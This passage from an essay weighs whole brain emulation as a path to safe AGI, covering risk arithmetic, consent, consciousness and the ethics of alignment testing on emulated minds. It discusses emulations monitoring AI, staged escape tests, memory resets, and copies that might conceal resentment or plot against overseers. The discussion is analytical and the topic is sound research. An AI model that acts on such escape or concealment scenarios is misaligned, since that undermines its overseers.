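This is lower than a only if

b < (a − e) / (1 − e)

The table assumes that AI carries a 20% risk if it comes first. The figures are only examples.

| Risk of emulation transition (e) | Risk of later AI transition (b) | Total risk | Compared with 20% |
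|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 14.5% | Lower |
| 5% | 20% | 24% | Higher |
| 15% | 10% | 23.5% | Higher |
| 15% | 2% | 16.7% | Lower |

Developing emulation first is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of the later AI transition by more than the risk it adds. If the emulation transition is itself 5% risky, it is hard to justify for someone who puts the risk from AI at only 5%, but someone who puts it at 80% has much more to gain.

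Salamon's reasons for optimism in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* are mostly about b. She suggests that many copies of fast emulated people could monitor AI systems that a biological person would be too slow to follow. They would also have more time to think per unit of computing power, so they might build AI from a deep theory instead of brute force. In her talk, she imagines a country with a four-year lead over its rivals. If its emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety before anyone caught up.

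The hardware estimates undermine that example. At djbinder's ceiling of five times real time, a four-year lead would give each emulation 20 years of thinking time. If memory traffic limits emulations to 1.7 times real time, each would get less than seven. Twenty years would still be valuable, but a rival with cheap AI researchers could do more work in the same four years.

Speed could make b worse too. Emulated people could work on making AI more powerful as easily as on making it safe. If both kinds of research sped up equally, neither would gain on the other, but everyone else, including governments, courts and voters, would still move at the old pace and have less time to react. A world that has just been through an emulation race may also be more divided and have more computing power than before. But if the first transition left one trustworthy coalition in charge, it could slow AI down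 for as long as it needed.

On e, Salamon argues in the abstract for her earlier presentation that people already know enough about human psychology to prepare in advance, by choosing candidates carefully and designing institutions that reward good behaviour. She also reports that the vast majority of participants in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would allow a safer entrance to AGI. The poll is better evidence of what enthusiasts believed at the time than of the risk.

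However, the first emulations might not be people anyone would have chosen. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, considers whether unreliable first emulations could still help to produce better ones. An operator might, for instance, run a disturbed copy for an hour at a time, give it only problems whose answers others can check, and then restore it to its starting state. This could work for adjusting a neuron model, but it would be a poor way to settle whether the next version had sound judgement, because that is hard to check.

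Technology coupling makes the sum worse again. Suppose that an attempt to build emulations has a probability q of producing neuromorphic AI instead, with a 30% risk of catastrophe. Otherwise it succeeds, at the 14.5% total in the first row of the table. Overall, the risk is

0.30q + 0.145(1 − q)

This stays below 20% only if q is less than about 35%. Bostrom's prediction that neuromorphic AI would come first implies a much higher q. To support a crash programme anyway, someone would have to think that neuromorphic AI is no worse than the AI they would otherwise get, or that AI from scratch is extremely dangerous.

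All these calculations assume that emulation has a real chance of coming first, which few forecasters now believe. Salamon mentions another order that fits the forecasts better, in which a partly controlled AGI helps people build emulations, and the emulations then build a more sophisticated AGI. The limited AGI, rather than the emulation, would then be the first dangerous step. Its developers would have to make it strong enough to do most of the neuroscience but weak enough to control. They would also have to leave it unimproved for the year or more that the emulations would take to build, and for however long the emulated people needed after that.

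## Moral argument: consent, moral status and the treatment of emulations

Whether emulation comes before or after AGI, someone has to volunteer for the first scan, and the known methods will kill them. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, which draws on an interview with Sandberg, compares this to assisted suicide with unknown odds of success. How bad it would be depends partly on whether the emulation is the same person as the volunteer.

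### Would the volunteer survive?

The philosopher David Chalmers set out arguments on both sides of whether a digital copy would be the same person as the original in *The Singularity* (2010). In one hypothetical case, a scanner copies Dave's brain without harming it, and the copy, DigiDave, starts running as Dave walks out of the laboratory. Most people would say DigiDave is someone new. But DigiDave would be exactly the same if the scan had killed Dave, and it is hard to see how Dave's death could turn somebody else into Dave.

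Suppose engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with an electronic part that does the same job. He keeps talking, working and remembering throughout, and after 100 months his brain is entirely artificial. Losing 1% of a brain doesn't normally end a person, so there seems to be no month in which he died. If he survives a replacement that takes eight years, he should presumably survive one that takes an hour, and a one-hour replacement begins to look a lot like a destructive scan.

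Chalmers was reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement of the brain, and less sure that they would survive destructive uploading. Arguments from small steps can fail, though, since removing one hair never makes anyone bald but removing all of them does. Nobody knows how to replace a brain gradually, and every scanning method in the engineering estimates starts with a dead brain.

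In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and Chalmers, just over half said that uploading would be death, and only about a quarter said survival. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist interviewed by the McGovern Institute, doubts that she would be alive in a meaningful sense as thoughts on a computer, because she sees herself as her body as much as her thoughts. Derek Parfit, by contrast, argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is the continuity of someone's memories and character. On his view, a volunteer could be content with a good copy even if it isn't strictly the same person.

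The scan might also fail. The median neuroscientist in the 2024 survey put the chance of success at 40%, or 62% with earlier recordings from the same brain. A volunteer who accepts those figures, and sees a 50% chance that the copy would be them, would estimate their chance of waking up at 20% or 31%. Someone with a terminal illness might reasonably accept those odds, but a healthy researcher of 40 would be giving up decades of life. A laboratory that accepted only dying volunteers couldn't choose its researchers for talent alone.

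### Consent on behalf of a copy

An adult can arguably consent to risking their own life, but it is less clear that they can consent to anything on behalf of their copies. If a laboratory starts fifty copies of Dave, they can't all be Dave. If copies A and B were both the same person as Dave, they would be the same person as each other, yet A may be bored while B is enjoying himself. At least 49 of the copies must therefore be new people who did not sign the contract themselves, even though they remember doing so.

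Each copy remembers Dave's reasons for volunteering and will probably still agree with them on the first morning, so he isn't like a conscript. But biological people can't sign away the right to change their minds. A participant in a medical trial may leave at any time, and courts generally don't force employees to keep working.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, compares an emulated person to a small child, because both depend on other people for their survival. Adults often depend on others too, for instance when they board a plane, but they choose to do so, and an emulation can't choose before it exists. Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a healthy child, on condition that a man called Balthasar holds a remote control that can alter the child's personality or kill the child. Balthasar may accept if everyone in his world reliably does what is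 right, but not if everyone is cruel. The real world lies somewhere in between, so Chomanski thinks that whether it is permissible to create an emulation depends on which institutions protect it from whoever controls it.

### Would an emulation be conscious?

An emulation may not be someone who can be wronged. The case that it is rests mostly on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Pain, for example, is the state that injury usually causes and that makes a creature wince, worry and avoid what hurt it. An emulation reproduces the causal relations inside the brain, so if functionalism is right, a good enough emulation has the original's mental states, including the conscious ones.

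Chalmers also uses gradual replacement to support this conclusion. As the engineers replace parts of Dave's brain, his experience might vanish all at once, which would make one tiny part implausibly important. It might fade, in which case Dave would insist that he saw bright red while experiencing a washed-out pink, and would be badly wrong about his own mind while reasoning as well as ever. Or it might stay, which Chalmers finds most plausible. A sceptic who accepts that replacing a brain with a machine would make experience fade has to explain how someone could lose almost all of it without noticing.

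Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, leads to a different answer. According to the theory, consciousness depends on the physical causes and effects inside a system, not on the program it runs. A theorist calculates how tightly the system's present state constrains its past and future, then finds the cut through the system that weakens those constraints least. The amount lost at that cut, Φ (phi), measures how far the system is conscious as a single whole. Each neuron in a brain acts physically on thousands of others, so even the least damaging cut removes much of that constraint. In an ordinary computer, each transistor drives only a few others, and the circuits that simulate one neuron are simulating another moments later, so Φ stays very low however sophisticated the software is.

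If this theory is correct, a perfect emulation of Dave on ordinary AI chips would talk like Dave but feel almost nothing. The same emulation on a machine with physical connections like the brain's might feel as much as he did. A volunteer who hoped to survive would want brain-like hardware, while a laboratory that wanted to avoid hurting anyone would want ordinary chips.

Neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on being alive. On his account, brains evolved to keep bodies alive, and emotions are rooted in the brain's predictions about the state of its body. Neurons are also living cells that burn energy and constantly rebuild themselves, so what a brain does can't be cleanly separated from what it is made of, as software can be from a computer. A computer model of a brain therefore might not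 feel anything, just as aModel of a storm doesn't make anything wet.

Functionalists reply that a computer model of a calculator really does add. The dispute is therefore about whether consciousness is like addition, which a computer model can carry out, or like rain, which it can only simulate. No experiment has settled this. More detailed emulations would weaken some biological objections. Chomanski reports a suggestion by Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness may arise from the way neurons pass information between electrical and chemical forms. An emulation that included detail below the level of whole neurons might capture this process if the chemistry matters only for what it does, but no emulation on a computer would be conscious if the actual chemicals matter.

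In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) say they think the case for the biological views and for integrated information theory is weak. They cite surveys in which 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards consciousness in future AI systems and 22% leaned against it. Among consciousness scientists, 67% thought machines could be conscious and 12% thought they could not. Surveys can't settle the question, but these results make it hard to be confident that an emulation would feel nothing.

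### Asking the emulation

Sandberg told Live Science that building a human emulation and asking it whether it is conscious, or in pain, would start to give philosophers relevant information. A faithful emulation would almost certainly say yes. But it would say yes because it reproduces the causes of Dave's speech, and Dave would have said yes. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the answer = odds before × P(says yes | conscious) ÷ P(says yes | not conscious)

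Both probabilities are close to 1, so the odds hardly change. A "no" would be more interesting, but it would mainly suggest that the copy was faulty.

Functionalists have a good answer to this. Activity in Dave's neurons also produces Dave's own reports, and we believe him. If the same pattern of causes can produce the same words without any experience, it is unclear why anyone's words are evidence of experience. One reason to trust Dave more is that he is made of the same material as his listener, which matters a great deal if Seth is right but not at all if the functionalists are. Brain measurements don't solve the problem. Lienkaemper points out that no theory of consciousness is well enough established to make such a measurement trustworthy, and that a test valid for human brains might not be valid for machines.

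An emulation might deserve moral consideration even if it isn't conscious. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that philosophers still disagree about whether moral status requires consciousness, and Bradley and Saad mention theories on which having desires or goals could be enough. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that two beings can differ in moral status only if they differ in some relevant way, and that only psychological and social differences are directly relevant. A faithful emulation of Dave would have Dave's psychology, though a follower of Seth would deny that it has the part of that psychology that matters morally.

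Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give an emulation at least a 50% chance of being conscious and having moral interests. They consider it unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that its interests are comparable to a person's, and argue that even 1% would make mistreatment hard to justify. The strength of the 1% argument depends on scale. If fifty emulated researchers each live through five years, they live 250 years in total. Mistreating them throughout would be equivalent, in expectation, to mistreating a real person for two and a half years at 1%, or 125 years at 50%. Two and a half years is still serious, but it might not stop a government that expected to save millions of lives.

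### Emulated animals and damaged people

These questions will arise for mice long before anyone scans a human volunteer. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a principle of analogy for emulated animals. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* reports the principle as assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. Under this principle, if pinching a live mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's tail. Sandberg doesn't claim to know that the emulated mouse feels the pinch. He favors caution because he expects no agreement or easy proof on whether software can suffer.

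Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. This would work well when an emulated animal replaces a live one in a drug trial, but badly when the aim is to test emulation itself. A mouse that can't feel pain doesn't behave like a normal mouse, and a team about to scan a human needs to know that the whole method works, including the emulation of pain. Emulation wouldn't spare live animals at first either. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg warned an audience that developing accurate virtual animals will probably require experiments on real ones.

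The rule is also harder to apply to failed emulations. An early emulated mouse with badly set synapses could be in a state that no living mouse has ever been in, so there is no original to compare it with. Bradley and Saad use the term "alien harms" for kinds of suffering that humans can't undergo or imagine.

Early human emulations could fail too. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed scans might produce brain-damaged people whom we would have a duty to look after. He argues that if doctors may not let a biological patient in the same condition die, operators may not switch off the emulated one. A project could end up with many emulated "patients" who use a lot of computing power, teach the researchers nothing further and have no realistic hope of a cure.

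Each patient would cost about $350 million a year to run, so a laboratory would be strongly tempted to pause them instead. Storing 3.5 petabytes would cost a few million dollars at the cloud price Payne gives for mouse images, and a paused patient presumably feels nothing. Sandberg is unsure whether pausing would be acceptable. It seems defensible if the laboratory is working on a repair and has set money aside to restart the patient. Otherwise, it is hard to distinguish from deletion. Building a better emulation from the same scan wouldn't fulfill the laboratory's duty to the patient, because the healthy copy would be someone else and the patient would still be in storage.

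### Emma

Bradley and Saad argue that making an AI system safe conflicts with treating it decently whenever the system might matter morally. Their main example is Emma, an emulation that a fictional company called OpenMind builds in 2080. OpenMind averages the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so Emma isn't a copy of any one person. The resulting mind is incoherent at first, and OpenMind adjusts it over the equivalent of millions of years until it can think.

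The company then tests what Emma would do with power. It tricks her into believing she has escaped and gives her fake chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, alters her brain and tries again. It induces fear whenever she has an unwelcome thought, until she stops having it. It keeps resetting her to productive states, such as how she felt just after a holiday. After about ten million years of her time, which take just under two calendar years, it starts renting her out.

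The numbers are implausible by current hardware estimates. Fitting ten million years of experience into two years would take a million emulations running at once, each at five times real time, on 20 billion of today's AI chips. But Bradley and Saad don't offer Emma as a forecast, and most of what OpenMind does to her would be wrong even if it happened only once.

They identify ten wrongs: creating her for such a purpose, destroying her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, spying on her, exploiting her labour, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her any political say. Not all of these would apply to a faithful copy of a trusted researcher. OpenMind has to shape Emma's values because she starts without coherent ones, but Dave's copy would already have Dave's values, and rewriting them would defeat the purpose of copying him. Brainwashing would still be a concern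 if the copy were slightly off and engineers kept adjusting it until it said the right things. Six of the wrongs would be hard to avoid even with a good copy.

| Wrong | How it would arise in an alignment laboratory | What the volunteer's prior consent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Deleting copies each evening or at the end of the project | Little, since a copy may want to go on living |
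| Deception | Staging emergencies or escapes to see what the copy does | A lot, if the volunteer agreed to unannounced tests |
| Surveillance | Recording every spike in the copy's brain | Something, though no employee has ever had to accept so much |
| Exploitation | Unpaid work with no other employer available | Something, if the copy can spend the pay and leave |
| Confinement | Keeping the copy off the internet because it knows secrets | Something, if the confinement has an end date |
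| Disenfranchisement | No vote, property or right to make contracts | Nothing, because only a change in the law can fix it |

The daily reset from the cost estimates looks especially bad. Sandberg describes "partial deaths" that seem less terrible than ordinary ones, as when an emulation takes a risk, is destroyed and is restored from a backup without its latest memories. The restored emulation carries on with its life, but no copy does if a laboratory starts the same rested copy every morning and deletes it every night. A year of this produces some 250 people who each live for one working day. Someone who sees all of them as a single self might not mind, but Dave would have to believe that before the scan, and his copy would have to still believe it when it was about to be deleted.

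OpenMind could try to compensate Emma by giving her pleasure. Bradley and Saad reply, with an example from Eric Schwitzgebel, that no one can justify punching a colleague by having once supported her pay rise. Pleasure given to one copy also doesn't compensate another copy that no longer exists. Or OpenMind could give Emma a deep desire to serve. Bradley and Saad doubt that such a desire makes the treatment acceptable even for a being that starts out with it, and Emma would acquire hers only through the treatment it is supposed to excuse.

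An alignment laboratory would most naturally defend its treatment of emulations by arguing that the alternative is worse. Bradley and Saad are suspicious of this defence, since people have excused many atrocities as sacrifices for the greater good. They add that if every company mistreats its emulations for fear of less scrupulous rivals, together the companies create the race they fear. This argument is strong against a company that wants market share. It is weaker against a government facing a real risk of extinction, because many people accept that a state may conscript soldiers in a war of survival, though even conscripts get pay, leave and a discharge date.

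### Emulation under a moratorium

Bradley and Saad don't treat emulation as a way out of the conflict. The policy that follows most directly from their argument is a global moratorium on advanced emulations as well as deep learning systems until the world has an adequate plan for both alignment and ethical treatment. In Emma's story, governments have banned more advanced AI, but OpenMind can build her because the ban doesn't cover emulation. Supporters of emulated researchers want a moratorium with the same exemption.

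They concede that a global ban may be unrealistic and tentatively suggest four milder policies. Governments could prohibit particular designs, such as those that combine signs of consciousness with dangerous abilities. Governments could also fund research into which systems have moral interests, extend legal protection to systems that might, or tax mistreatment. The tax would be the product of two scores, one for how many signs of moral status a system shows and one for how badly its owner would be treating it if it had moral status. An emulated person would score close to the maximum on the first, so the tax would depend almost entirely on how its owner treated it. A laboratory that reset its emulated researchers every night might owe as much in tax as it saved.

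### Volunteers with rights

A supporter of the plan can object that Emma is the wrong model, because fifty well-informed adults could volunteer, help write the rules and keep enforceable rights after the scan. This would answer several of Bradley and Saad's points about consent, including that Emma can't consent to the process that makes her able to consent, and that OpenMind has to deceive her so thoroughly that any later agreement would be uninformed. Dave exists before the scan and can read the protocol. He can agree to surprise tests without knowing when they will come, as airline staff do with security checks. But Bradley and Saad also doubt that consent lasts when a mind changes a great deal, and this doubt applies to Dave's copies after five or ten years in a computer.

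The obvious remedy is to ask each copy again at regular intervals, with somebody from outside the laboratory present, and to let it stop. Some would. If 2% of the copies resign in each month of their own time, the share still working after five years is

0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 30%

On average, about 58% of the team would be at work over the period, so fifty researchers would supply 146 researcher-years instead of 250.

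A right to go on living costs more. Without it, the right to resign means little, because a copy that expects deletion will keep working. Supporting one person costs $350 million in the first year after the project. If the price of computing halves every two years for good, the total over all later years is

$350 million ÷ (1 − 0.707) ≈ $1.2 billion

where 0.707 is the factor by which the price falls each year. For all fifty, that comes to about $60 billion, more than three times the $17.5 billion that the research itself costs. Together, the two rights raise the price of a researcher-year from $70 million to about $530 million.

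BioEdge asks whether emulations might claim a right to run from time to time. If ten retired copies took turns on one set of chips, the support bill would fall to $6 billion and the price of a researcher-year to about $160 million. At five times real time, each copy would still experience about six months of life per calendar year.

Other rights would reduce the laboratory's control more than they would raise its spending. If operators can't reset a copy without its agreement, they lose their simplest remedy when its judgement starts to drift. If the copy can keep some of its thoughts private, they lose evidence about whether it is loyal. Chomanski favours several competing institutions over a single protector, because a supplier has less power over someone who can get what they need elsewhere. For an emulated person, this would mean being able to move to another host. But few organisations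 own 20,000 spare AI chips, and an alignment laboratory would strongly want to prevent a researcher from leaving with its secrets, whether the researcher chose to go or was stolen.

The law would also need to change. Live Science lists some of Sandberg's questions, such as whether a contract or a marriage binds both copies, whether a copy is guilty of what the original did, and who owns the house. He raises the possibility of stuffing ballot boxes with copies too. At $350 million a year per copy, ballot stuffing is not an urgent problem, but the law would have to settle ownership sooner, because fifty copies would all remember buying the same house.

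Decent treatment would also help with safety, which Bradley and Saad's framing somewhat underplays. A copy that can complain, resign and go on living has much less reason to hide its resentment or plot against its employer. This works better for Dave than for Emma, because people have known Dave for years and have some basis for trusting him with these freedoms. But the same rights would also protect a subtly damaged copy of Dave from people trying to detect the damage.

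The case for emulated researchers assumes an emergency, and that is when a laboratory would be most tempted to break these protections. A director who believed in the emergency would find it very hard to honour a resignation or to keep chips running for retired emulations. Volunteers would therefore need someone outside the laboratory, such as a court with its own engineers, to have the power to stop a reset or a deletion, and this arrangement would have to be in place before the scan.
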